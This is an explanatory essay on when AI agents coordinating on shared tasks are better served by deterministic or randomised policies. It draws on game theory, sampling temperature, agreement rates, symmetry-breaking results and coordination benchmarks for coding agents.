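# Randomised versus deterministic policies for coordinating AI agents

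## What does it mean for an AI agent to act at random?

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Developers now often run several agents on one job, and these are frequently copies of the same model. Suppose two copies start with the same instructions and the same list of tasks, A, B and C. Each must pick a task at the same moment, without exchanging messages. In one version of the job, each task needs both copies, so they finish a task only if both pick it. In another version, each task can take only one copy, so if both pick the same task, they block each other and finish nothing.

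Each copy of an agent could pick the same way every time, or it could leave the pick partly to chance. Game theorists have studied the choice between these approaches for decades. For language models, this choice is now also an everyday software setting, the sampling temperature, which largely controls how much chance is involved.

*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment called DivvyBench that closely matches the example. Agents running the same language model with the same prompt collect coloured balls from a table. In each step, an agent takes a "competitive" ball only if no other agent selects it, while a "cooperative" ball counts only if every agent selects it. Some episodes include both kinds, so the same agents have to make different choices on one ball and the same choice on the next.

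### Policies

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn an observation into an action. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a course on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), distinguishes an observation, which may leave out information, from the state, which describes the world completely. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation. A randomised policy draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same observation can lead to task A one time and task B another. In game theory, the corresponding terms are pure strategy and mixed strategy.

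Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, study many-step jobs done by teams that share a reward and cannot communicate. They define a deterministic policy as a mapping from everything the agent has observed so far to an action. The agent needs no record of its past actions, since it can work them out from its observations. They divide randomised policies into two types. An agent with a "mixed" policy draws one deterministic policy at random at the start and follows it. An agent with a "stochastic" policy draws an action at random at every step, and it may have to remember its past actions because it can no longer work them out from its observations alone. When the job is a single choice, as with tasks A, B and C, drawing a policy is the same as drawing an action.

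### Two games

A matching game rewards the agents for choosing the same action. With only two tasks, and a reward of 1 for success, the payoffs are as follows (agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell):

| Matching game | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 picks B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Drivers who meet on a narrow road play this game. Either side will do, provided both keep to the same one.

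An anti-coordination game rewards the agents for choosing different actions:

| Anti-coordination game | Agent 2 picks A | Agent 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 picks A** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 picks B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two robots standing between two charging bays. Each bay can serve one robot at a time, and each robot sets off without knowing where the other is going. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) calls a game with the same payoffs the "XOR game", after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Its version for more players rewards them only when they all choose different actions.

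Swapping the names of agent 2's tasks turns one table into the other. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) make this point with a coin in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*: choosing the same side and choosing opposite sides are equivalent problems for players who ignore the labels "heads" and "tails". But real players do pay attention to labels. Two copies of a model given the same prompt see the same labels, and whatever draws one copy towards "A" also draws the other.

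Such copies are identical agents, meaning agents that run the same policy and receive the same observation. Identical agents can still act differently if they sample their actions. Patil and colleagues account for this by treating the random numbers as one more input. They define two agents as homogeneous if they produce the same output whenever they receive the same input and the same string of random bits. Two sampling copies that pick different tasks must therefore have drawn different random numbers, but they need not differ in any other way.

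### How a language model arrives at an action

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. The model takes the text so far and computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

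pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, T is the sampling temperature, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A program called the decoder then selects a token and adds it to the text. The model computes new scores, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

Suppose the model answers with a single token, and its scores for the three tasks are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, with every other token scoring too low to matter. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

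Temperature scales the gaps between scores. If token A scores 2 and token B scores 1, the odds of A against B are exp((2 − 1) / T), so A is 2.7 times as likely as B at temperature 1, 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, and only 1.6 times as likely at 2. Raising the temperature moves probability from the highest-scoring token towards lower-scoring ones, and lowering it does the reverse, but the ranking stays the same.

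Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Software treats "temperature zero" as a special case that means greedy decoding, because putting T = 0 into the formula would mean dividing by zero. When two tokens tie for the top score, the formula divides the probability equally between them as T shrinks towards zero, but a greedy decoder typically takes whichever comes first in the vocabulary. The greedy choice is therefore deterministic even in a tie, as Hydari and Iqbal note.

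At any temperature above zero, the decoder needs a random number to select a token. It gets one from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence of numbers that pass for random in practice. The decoder divides the line from 0 to 1 into one stretch per token, each as long as that token's probability, and selects the token whose stretch contains the next number. In the example at temperature 1, A covers 0 to 0.665, B covers 0.665 to 0.910, and C covers the rest, so a draw of 0.31 selects A and a draw of 0.70 selects B. The seed determines the whole sequence, so the same seed gives the same draws in the same order.

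Many decoders also trim the list of tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With k = 2 in the example, C drops out, and A and B rise to 0.73 and 0.27.

In the last step, software around the model turns text into an action by reading the finished output and extracting an instruction, such as a tool call. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a few different tokens in a customer-support agent's output cause the software to escalate a case instead of looking up an order. Most differences in wording don't change the action. For example, "I will take task B" and "Task B, please" lead to the same action.

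The link between temperature and behaviour is more complicated when an agent reasons in writing before it chooses. Such an agent samples hundreds or thousands of tokens, and its probability of picking task B is the combined probability of every text that ends in B. The softmax formula gives the probability of each token, but applying it once does not give the probability of the action. The one-token example is exact only for an agent that answers without reasoning first.

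### The agreement rate

Let pᵢ be the probability that one agent picks action i, and qᵢ the probability that the other does. If the agents choose independently, both pick action i with probability pᵢ × qᵢ. Adding this up over all the actions gives the probability that they pick the same one:

agreement rate = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ

Ballestero and colleagues define the agreement rate in the same way and use it to score language models in an experiment. They show that it directly determines the agents' expected payoff. In a matching game, the agents earn 1 when they agree and 0 when they do not, so their expected payoff equals the agreement rate. In an anti-coordination game, they earn 1 when they disagree, so their expected payoff is one minus the agreement rate.

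When two copies of one model receive the same prompt, p and q are the same distribution, so the agreement rate is the sum of the squared probabilities. In the example at temperature 1, this is 0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090², or about 0.51.

| Temperature | Picks A | Picks B | Picks C | Agreement rate (payoff in the matching game) | Payoff in the anti-coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
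| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 0.39 | 0.61 |

As the temperature rises further, the three probabilities and the agreement rate each approach one third. Trimming the list to the two most likely options (top-k sampling with k = 2) raises the agreement rate at temperature 1 from 0.51 to 0.61.

The agreement rate depends on how much the two distributions overlap, which is different from how random each agent is. A second model with the scores reversed, giving C 2, B 1 and A 0, is exactly as random as the original at temperature 1, yet the two agree only about 18 per cent of the time. Under greedy decoding they never agree, because one always picks A and the other always picks C. An agent that picks uniformly among three tasks agrees with any independent partner exactly one third of the time, because every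 qᵢ in the sum is multiplied by 1/3.

With more than two agents, "all the same" and "all different" are no longer the only possible outcomes, because some agents can match while others differ. Yuan and colleagues give the general formulas. The probability that N independent copies all pick the same target is the sum of the Nth powers of the target probabilities. To get the probability that they all pick different targets, multiply the probabilities within each possible set of N targets, add up those products, and multiply the total by N!, the number of ways to assign N targets to N agents. In the example, three copies at temperature 1 all pick the same target with probability about 0.31 and all pick different targets with probability about 0.09. In the remaining 60 per cent or so of cases, two copies pick the same target and the third picks another, which is a failure if the job requires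 full agreement or a full split.

### Three sources of randomness

All these sums assume that the agents choose independently. Whether they do depends on where the random numbers come from.

With private randomness, each agent draws its own random numbers. One copy might draw 0.31 and pick A while the other draws 0.70 and picks B. The draws are independent, so we can multiply pᵢ by qᵢ, and the table above applies.

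With a shared seed, every agent starts its generator from the same number and computes the same sequence. If one copy draws 0.70, so does the other, and both pick B. An observer who watched only one copy over many different seeds would still see it pick A about 67 per cent of the time and B about 24 per cent. But two identical copies that use the same draws in the same way agree every time, at any temperature, so the sum of squares no longer gives the probability that they agree.

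Some serving software, the programs that run models and answer requests, lets a developer set this directly. *Deterministic Inference*, a documentation page for one such program, SGLang, shows how to attach a sampling seed to each request. Repeating the seed reproduces the response, and changing it produces a different one. Once the seed is set, and provided nothing else varies, every later choice follows from the observations. Drawing a seed at the start of a job therefore amounts to drawing one deterministic policy and keeping it, which is one of Oliehoek and colleagues' two types of randomised policy.

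Uncontrolled variation is an unintended effect of the serving software and the hardware. The scores can shift slightly between runs, partly because of which other requests the server is processing, so even a greedy decoder can give two different answers to the same prompt. *Reproducibility*, a page in the documentation for vLLM, another widely used serving program, states that vLLM does not guarantee reproducible results by default, for the sake of speed. Even with the relevant settings switched on, the guarantee covers only runs on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. Unlike temperature, this variation has no setting that adjusts its size, and a developer cannot read off the probabilities it produces.

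Uncontrolled variation is easy to confuse with a difference in what the agents observe. Hydari and Iqbal list many ways in which two runs that look the same can diverge before the model computes anything, such as different search results, a changed database or a later clock time. Copies that receive different text are no longer identical agents, so even a deterministic policy may send them to different tasks.

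Uncontrolled variation also makes a seed less reliable, because the same random draw can select a different token if the probabilities have changed. OpenAI's guidance on the seed setting for its models offered only a "best effort" at repeatable sampling. The setting may also be unavailable. A developer on the company's forum, in a thread titled *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reported that one of OpenAI's programming interfaces had marked the seed as deprecated and that a newer one had no seed setting.

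## When is a team best served by deterministic agents?

When all the agents share one payoff and the designer can write a separate policy for each, some set of deterministic policies does at least as well as any set that involves chance. This holds in the matching game and also in the anti-coordination game, where the designer can send agent 1 to task A and agent 2 to task B.

### The proof

Suppose agent 1 picks action i with probability pᵢ, agent 2 independently picks action j with probability qⱼ, and the team then earns u(i, j). The team's expected payoff is

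U = Σᵢ pᵢVᵢ, where Vᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼu(i, j)

Vᵢ is the team's expected payoff if agent 1 always picks action i and agent 2 keeps its current policy. It does not depend on agent 1's own probabilities, so the team's overall expected payoff, U, is linear in those probabilities. U is an average of the Vᵢ weighted by them and cannot exceed the largest Vᵢ. The designer can therefore move all of agent 1's probability to the action with the largest Vᵢ without lowering U, then hold agent 1 fixed and do the same for agent 2, and so on through a team of any size. So for every randomised joint policy there is a deterministic one at least as good. If the number of actions is finite, so is the number of deterministic joint policies, and the best of them is optimal.

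In the matching game, suppose both agents pick A with probability 0.6. They agree 52 per cent of the time. If agent 2 keeps this policy, the team earns 0.6 on average when agent 1 always picks A and 0.4 when it always picks B, so the designer makes agent 1 always pick A. Agent 2's best reply is then to always pick A too, and the team earns 1.

Randomness is unnecessary here. The proof has each agent switch, one at a time, to a deterministic best reply to the others. Mixing two actions does no harm if they do equally well against the partner's policy. But not every set of deterministic policies works well. For example, two models that rank the tasks in opposite orders sometimes agree when they sample, but never under greedy decoding.

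### Teams that act over many steps

Most jobs take more than one step, and each agent sees only part of what is going on. The standard model for such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent receives its own, possibly incomplete, observation of the world's state and picks an action. The combined actions set the probabilities of the next state, and the whole team receives a single reward. The team aims to maximise the expected total reward.

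Oliehoek and colleagues prove that a Dec-POMDP with a fixed number of steps always has an optimal deterministic joint policy. An agent's deterministic policy is a table with one action for each possible record of observations. If the agent randomises at every step, each entry holds probabilities over actions instead. The record grows with each step, so the agent uses any entry at most once in a run. With all other entries fixed, the expected reward is therefore an average of the rewards expected from each action, weighted by the probabilities in that entry. The designer can replace those probabilities with the best single action without lowering the expected reward, and repeat this for every entry and every agent.

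This makes the search for an optimal policy finite, but it can still be very long. Suppose two agents each have three actions and two possible observations. For a two-step job, each agent needs a table with three entries, which gives 27 possible tables per agent and 729 joint policies. With four steps there are about 2 × 10¹⁴ joint policies, and with six about 10⁶⁰. Bernstein and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that finding the best joint policy is complete for the complexity class NEXP. In the worst case, the running time of every known method shows this kind of growth.

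Developers usually train teams of agents by trial and error, which requires randomness because an agent that never tries an action never learns what it earns. They can remove the randomness after training. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained teams on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and Overcooked, a cooking game, with an unusually large bonus for spreading probability over many actions. The bonus lowered the teams' scores, but the teams often recovered what they had lost when the researchers then made every agent always take its most probable action.

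In a third game, Yokai, teams still played extremely poorly after this step when the bonus was large enough to bring all training runs to the same policy. In the idealised case that Forkel and colleagues analyse, once training has settled, an agent's most probable action is the best one against partners who are still randomising. Making one agent deterministic is then safe, as in the proof above, but there is no such guarantee when all of them become deterministic at once, which accounts for some of the risk.

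### What randomness costs in a matching game

Suppose two agents have settled on action A, but each independently chooses B one time in 20. They match with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.905, so this small amount of randomness produces a mismatch in nearly one step out of ten.

The risk of a mismatch compounds over a long job. If the agents have an independent one-in-ten chance of a mismatch at each step, their chance of completing 20 steps without one is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the team would have to cut its mismatches to about one step in 190.

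How much this matters depends on the job. If each step earns its own reward, the team still collects 18 rewards out of 20 on average, which may be acceptable. The 12 per cent figure applies when a single mismatch makes the whole run fail. The effect also depends on when the agents draw their random numbers. Suppose each agent draws a deterministic policy once, at the start, and sticks to it, and the two policies clash in one run out of ten. Each run then has either no mismatches or 20, so the average is still 18 matched steps, but 90 per cent of runs have no mismatches. An agent that has to randomise in an all-or-nothing job should therefore do it once, at the start.

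If an agent knows nothing about its partner, choosing uniformly among n actions will match any independent partner's choice 1/n of the time, and Ballestero and colleagues prove that no policy can guarantee more. With ten actions, the agents match 10 per cent of the time, but a designer who controls both can raise this to 100 per cent by giving them the same fixed action.

### Planning around a partner

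Randomness in one agent also limits what a perfectly competent partner can achieve. Suppose two coding agents work on the same program at the same time. Agent 1 writes a lookup function, and agent 2 writes the code that calls it. The function could return its results as a list or as a dictionary (a table of labelled entries), and the calling code has to expect the right one. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use a mismatch between the function and the calling code as an illustration in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. The two edits merge without warning, but the program doesn't work.

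If agent 1 returns a dictionary in 70 per cent of runs, the best agent 2 can do is expect a dictionary and fail in the other 30 per cent. If agent 1 always returns a dictionary and agent 2 knows this, these failures no longer occur.

The second condition is easy to overlook. A deterministic agent doesn't help a partner that cannot work out what the agent will do. An agent that chooses at random can still be entirely predictable if it announces its choice before its partner has to act and then keeps to it. The partner needs a reliable prediction of the agent's action, and determinism is one way to provide it.

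Current coding agents coordinate poorly. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add a different feature to overlapping parts of a program. The agents could message each other freely. Pairs based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded only 25 per cent of the time, around half the rate of a single agent that built both features. Messages reduced clashing edits but did not raise the success rate.

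*AECP* (2026) summarises the failures that Khatua and colleagues found. In an expectation failure, an agent hears its partner's plan but does not take it into account. In a commitment failure, an agent does not make a change it promised, and its partner carries on as if the change were there. In a communication failure, the agents never exchange the information they need for a joint decision.

Newer models have the same problem. Mediratta and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on pairs of requests that call for incompatible edits to the same code, though a careful programmer can satisfy both. One agent with both requests succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for two agents working in parallel, each with one request and unaware of the other. When the requests only needed a shared interface, the figures were 86 and 57 per cent. Letting the agents communicate recovered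 a small part of the loss. They mostly discussed the right things, but often read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then built something else.

Two agents that don't know each other's requests will clash even under greedy decoding, so it would be wrong to attribute these gaps to sampling. The broken commitments are more relevant to the case for determinism. If an agent keeps its promises 70 per cent of the time, its partner is no better off than with the agent that returns a dictionary in 70 per cent of runs.

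### Where the theorem stops

**A common goal.** Suppose the two robots from the charging-bay example belong to different owners, and bay A charges faster. A robot gets 2 for having bay A to itself, 1 for having bay B to itself, and 0 if both go to the same bay. Sending robot 1 to A and robot 2 to B is stable, since neither gains by switching alone. The reverse assignment is also stable. Each owner prefers the assignment that gives their own robot bay A, so "optimal" no longer has a single meaning. The proof fails at its first step, because a switch that helps one robot may hurt the other.

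In other games, no pair of deterministic policies is stable. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ, so whichever way the coins lie, the loser would do better by turning their own coin over. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) note in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that in their model a stable set of policies always exists if the players may draw a deterministic policy at random at the start. A stable set without randomness is guaranteed only under further conditions.

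The theorem still holds when the team faces an opponent with a fixed policy, because that opponent is just part of the environment, but it fails against an opponent that can anticipate the team. If a guard always watches the same one of two doors, a thief who knows this will use the other, whereas a guard who chooses a door by tossing a coin will stop the thief half the time.

**Agents that remember.** Agents can meet the condition on memory even if they forget some earlier observations or choices. Fox and colleagues distinguish this forgetfulness from absent-mindedness, where an agent can't tell whether it has already made the decision in front of it. Forgetfulness alone gives no reason to randomise. In one of their examples, a player submits a move in advance and confirms it on the day of the game, and forfeits if the two differ. A player who forgets his first move will forfeit half his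 games if he tosses a coin both times, but he can avoid forfeiting any by always playing heads.

Absent-mindedness is different. The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). Before setting off, a driver plans the trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and taking neither leads to a motel (payoff 1). The exits look the same, and the driver will not remember whether they have already passed one.

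With a deterministic policy, the driver must do the same thing at both exits. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, so home is out of reach. Now let the driver exit with probability x, drawing afresh each time. The chance of getting home is (1 − x)x and the chance of reaching the motel is (1 − x)², so the expected payoff is

4x(1 − x) + (1 − x)² = 1 + 2x − 3x²

A coin toss at each exit (x = 1/2) earns 1.25. The best choice is x = 1/3, which earns 4/3. The proof fails because of the squared term, which arises because the driver uses the same probability twice in one trip. The payoff is therefore no longer a weighted average of the payoffs from "always exit" and "always continue". Tossing a single coin in the bar would not help, because the driver would then follow one of the two fixed plans and earn at most 1.

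Without absent-mindedness, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any randomised one, even if agents have other kinds of memory loss. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this result and credit it to work by Isbell in 1957. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) also relies on it.

Piccione and Rubinstein also saw a paradox in the example. A driver who planned never to exit arrives at an exit and reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now would earn 2 on average, better than the motel, so the driver wants to abandon the plan although nothing has changed. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the driver faces different considerations in the bar and on the road, and that careful analysis finds no inconsistency. The dispute matters little to a designer, who fixes the policy in advance, like the driver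 in the bar.

Fox and colleagues point out that any agent is absent-minded if its policy looks only at the current state and keeps no memory, which is a common set-up in reinforcement learning. For jobs with no fixed end, where a complete record would grow forever, *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) describes deterministic policies with a finite memory that come as close to the optimum as the designer likes. If the memory has to stay small, randomising may do better, but it is a poor substitute for memory. In the absent-minded driver problem, randomising raises the driver's payoff from 1 to 1.33, while a device that counted exits would raise it to 4.

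Piccione and Rubinstein recount that Isbell read problems like the driver's differently, treating the decision maker as an organisation with a different agent acting at each point. The organisation may be unable to give its agents different instructions, perhaps because it must keep those instructions simple. If there is one agent at each exit and both follow the same policy, the best they can earn is again 4/3, although neither has forgotten anything. With separate policies, "continue" for the first and "exit" for the second, they would earn 4.

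## Why can identical agents not divide work without a source of difference?

Developers who run several copies of one model often write a single policy for all of them, although separate policies would make it easy to divide work. If the shared policy is deterministic and the copies receive the same observations, they all pick the same task on the first step, block each other, and repeat this for as long as they run.

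### The impossibility proof

Take two copies of a deterministic agent. What a copy does next depends on its state, meaning everything it carries over from earlier steps, such as its instructions and its record of past events. Suppose both copies start in the same state, and nothing in their surroundings favours one over the other. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Both copies begin the step in the same state.
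2. They follow the same policy, so they send the same message and take the same action.
3. Each receives a message identical to the one it sent, and each observes the same result, for example that task A was blocked.
4. Each updates its state by the same rule from the same information, so both end the step in the same state.

The next step therefore begins just as this one did, and the argument repeats without end.

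A cleverer policy doesn't help. If the policy is to try another task after a clash, both copies pick A, then both move to B and clash again. If it is to wait, both wait. Exchanging messages doesn't help either. A copy that writes "I will take A" receives the same message from the other, and if it then gives way, so does the other.

Dana Angluin published this result in 1980, in *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors*, for networks of computers that have no names or numbers to tell them apart. The standard problem in such a network is to choose exactly one computer as leader. Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, recount her argument for four identical computers connected in a ring. Computers on opposite sides of the ring are always in the same state. If one declares itself leader, the opposite one does too, so the network either gets two leaders or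 never finishes. *Leader Election*, a chapter of lecture notes on distributed computing, gives the proof step by step and extends it to other symmetric layouts, including networks where every computer is connected to every other.

The proof assumes complete symmetry. A different name or position, or one extra line in a prompt, can be enough to make two copies act differently. So can timing, because real programs rarely run in perfect step and one copy may reach task A first. But differences in timing are a matter of luck, so a developer can't count on them, as a classic puzzle about shared resources shows.

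### The dining philosophers

Edsger Dijkstra devised a puzzle to model programs that compete for shared resources. Several philosophers sit around a table, with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. A hungry philosopher needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat, but can pick up only one at a time. If they all pick up the left chopstick and wait for the right one, nobody ever eats, a situation known as deadlock.

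Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, studied dining philosophers who all run the same program, start in the same state and have no central coordinator. A scheduler decides who moves next, so the philosophers need not act simultaneously. The program must work under any schedule, including one that goes round the table giving each philosopher one small action per round. Under that schedule, philosophers running a deterministic program who begin a round in the same state also end it in the same state, so no deterministic program can rule out deadlock.

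In their solution, a hungry philosopher tosses a coin to choose the left or right chopstick, waits until it is free and picks it up. If the other chopstick is also free, the philosopher takes it and eats. Otherwise, the philosopher puts the first one down and tosses again. Lehmann and Rabin prove that deadlock then has probability zero, even if the scheduler sees the result of every toss already made. An endless run of unlucky tosses is possible, but the chance of the run continuing shrinks towards zero over time. They present this as the first problem that randomised processors can solve and deterministic ones provably cannot.

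This program guarantees that somebody eats, but a particular philosopher can still starve, and Lehmann and Rabin needed a more elaborate program to prevent that. Progress may also be slow. *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study from the makers of PRISM, a tool for checking randomised systems, cites a bound by Lynch, Saias and Segala. If no hungry philosopher ever waits more than one time unit for a turn, somebody eats within 13 time units with probability at least 1/8.

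Lehmann and Rabin's solution also depends on the round table. *On the generalized dining philosophers problem* (Herescu and Palamidessi, 2001) shows that it can fail in other layouts of philosophers and chopsticks, and proposes a different solution based on random priorities. Coin tosses make the philosophers differ, but the rest of the program has to use that difference to ensure that someone eats.

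### What a shared policy can earn

Suppose two copies each pick task A with probability p and task B otherwise, using private randomness. They succeed if the first picks A and the second B, or the reverse:

P(success) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0 or 1, 0.18 when p is 0.9, and 0.42 when p is 0.7. It equals 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)², so it reaches its maximum of 1/2 when p is 1/2, which makes a fair coin the best policy and the two deterministic policies the worst.

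The proof that some deterministic joint policy is always optimal doesn't apply here, because changing p changes both agents' behaviour at once. The absent-minded driver likewise had a single probability for both exits.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) examines how this restriction affects teams that share a payoff. In its main example, two self-driving taxis serve two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The team earns 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if both serve the same group. If each taxi chooses by tossing a fair coin, the team earns 1.5 on average. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because either choice still earns 1.5 on average while the other taxi tosses a coin.

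Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A shared policy is locally optimal if no small change, made by all the agents together, raises the team's payoff. When the agents follow such a policy, no single agent can raise the payoff by changing its own policy, however large the change.

Suppose one agent could gain by switching to action a. If every agent shifts a small probability ε to action a, the chance that exactly one agent's action changes is roughly proportional to ε, and the chance that two or more change is roughly proportional to ε². When ε is small enough, nearly all the effect comes from cases where one agent changed, and by assumption those cases help on average. A small common change would therefore improve the shared policy, so the policy was not locally optimal.

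A developer might train one policy for the whole team until it stops improving, then train a single agent further to improve the result. If the shared policy has reached a local optimum, changing one agent cannot raise the payoff without at least one other agent changing too. In the taxi example, making one taxi always drive home leaves the average at 1.5. The average rises to 2 only when the other taxi also learns to always drive to work.

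A second theorem by Emmons and colleagues covers small changes that differ from one agent to the next. Except in certain degenerate games, a locally optimal shared policy withstands such changes only if it is deterministic. The fair coin is random, so it does not withstand them. If one taxi drives home 51 per cent of the time, the other does best by always driving to work, and the first should then always drive home. Emmons and colleagues describe this as instability, which is a concern for a team that wants to keep its policy. But it helps a team that wants to divide work, since a slight difference is enough to start the division.

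Even under a shared policy, randomising isn't always worthwhile. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that receive a reward of 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. Identical robots aiming for the larger reward would each have to choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, and exactly one would choose b only 39 per cent of the time. Always choosing a is better unless the larger reward is more than about 2.6 times the smaller one.

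One study tested how often randomness helps by searching for the best shared policy in thousands of generated games with two to five players and two to five actions. When the payoffs were random, the best policy found was randomised in 36 to 60 per cent of games, depending on the size of the game. When the highest payoffs required everyone to choose the same action, the best policy was always deterministic.

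### The ceiling for a single step

With more agents and tasks, each agent draws uniformly at random from the options instead of flipping a fair coin. Suppose N identical agents each pick one of K options without communicating, where K is at least N, and succeed only if all their picks are different.

Let x and y be the probabilities that the shared policy gives to two of the options. The probability of success is then a + b(x + y) + cxy, where a, b and c are non-negative and depend on the other options. There is no x² or y² term because the agents fail if two of them choose the same option. If x + y stays fixed, only xy can vary, and it is largest when x and y are equal. Evening out any two probabilities therefore never lowers the chance of success, so the uniform policy is best.

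Now imagine placing the agents one at a time. The first can go anywhere. The second avoids it with probability 1 − 1/K, the third avoids both with probability 1 − 2/K, and so on:

maximum P(all different) = (1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

This is the calculation behind the birthday problem, which asks how likely it is that no two people in a room share a birthday.

| Agents (N) | Options (K) | Best chance that all differ in one step |
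|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.63 |

Spare options help a lot, but even ten agents with a hundred options fail more than a third of the time. Yuan and colleagues, who derived the ceiling for their DivvyBench environment, point out that it depends only on N and K. It holds for every model, shared prompt and temperature, as long as the agents sample independently from the same distribution. Raising the temperature can at best bring the agents closer to the ceiling.

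The chance of at least one clash also grows over the course of a job. Suppose two agents have to clear eight options, and each option can be cleared only by one agent acting alone. Agents that divide the work perfectly need four steps. Identical agents that choose uniformly at random from the remaining options at each step avoid a clash with probability 7/8 on the first step, 5/6 on the second, 3/4 on the third and 1/2 on the last, so they finish in four steps only about 27% of the time.

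### Randomising until the agents differ

The agents do much better if they can retry after a clash. They then take about 5.7 steps on average to do the same job, compared with eight for one agent working alone, and they finish within ten steps about 98 per cent of the time. The last pair of options takes about two of the 5.7 steps, because the agents are again tossing a fair coin.

In many jobs, agents face the same choice repeatedly and can reuse an earlier success. Suppose two copies have to split tasks A and B in every round. In the first round, each tosses a coin to choose a task, and they toss again if they choose the same one. Once one has picked A and the other B, their histories differ, so they are no longer identical. From then on, the deterministic rule "repeat your last choice" keeps them on different tasks.

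Each round of coin tossing separates the agents with probability 1/2, so they need two rounds on average, and the chance that they are still clashing after ten is about one in a thousand. If they stop tossing and keep their tasks once they have separated, they lose about one round in a hundred on average, whereas agents that kept tossing would lose fifty. If one task is better than the other, the agents can instead swap tasks every round after separating, so that each gets the better one half the time.

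Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, developed the theory of such play for repeated games in which players share the same interests but cannot be sure which of several equally good outcomes their partners will aim for. The central restriction, as Goyal and Janssen (1996) explain in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, is that players in indistinguishable positions must use identical strategies. The best strategies within that restriction can use a first success as a precedent. Players can then repeat the successful actions or alternate between them and the other successful pair, and *Learning How to Cooperate* treats these options as equally good.

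Goyal and Janssen object that this tacitly assumes a convention. After one success, player 1 may expect both players to repeat their actions while player 2 expects them to alternate, so they fail to coordinate in the next round. Nothing in their shared history settles which expectation is correct. The objection is serious for agents built by different people, but weaker for copies of one agent, because the developer can write "repeat your last choice" into the policy that all of them run.

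Larger groups gain more from keeping successful choices. Suppose three agents must split three tasks. If everyone redraws after any clash, they need 4.5 rounds on average. If an agent that has a task to itself keeps it, and the others draw from the remaining tasks, the average falls to about 2.6. For ten agents and ten tasks, having everyone redraw after any clash would take more than 2,700 rounds on average. If agents instead keep the tasks they have to themselves, about four of the ten settle in the first round. The agents must be able to see which tasks are taken, or at least whether they clashed.

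*The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) studies the same measure, the expected number of rounds until two players first succeed. It determines how large this number can be under optimal play for every size of game in which the players either both win or both lose.

Agents can also separate by waiting for different lengths of time. Early Ethernet networks connected many computers to a single cable, and if two of them transmitted at once, both messages were lost. Each computer then waited a random number of short time slots before trying again, because two computers that waited the same fixed time would have collided again. The number was 0 or 1 after the first collision and from 0 to 3 after the second, and the range kept doubling with each further collision up to a limit.

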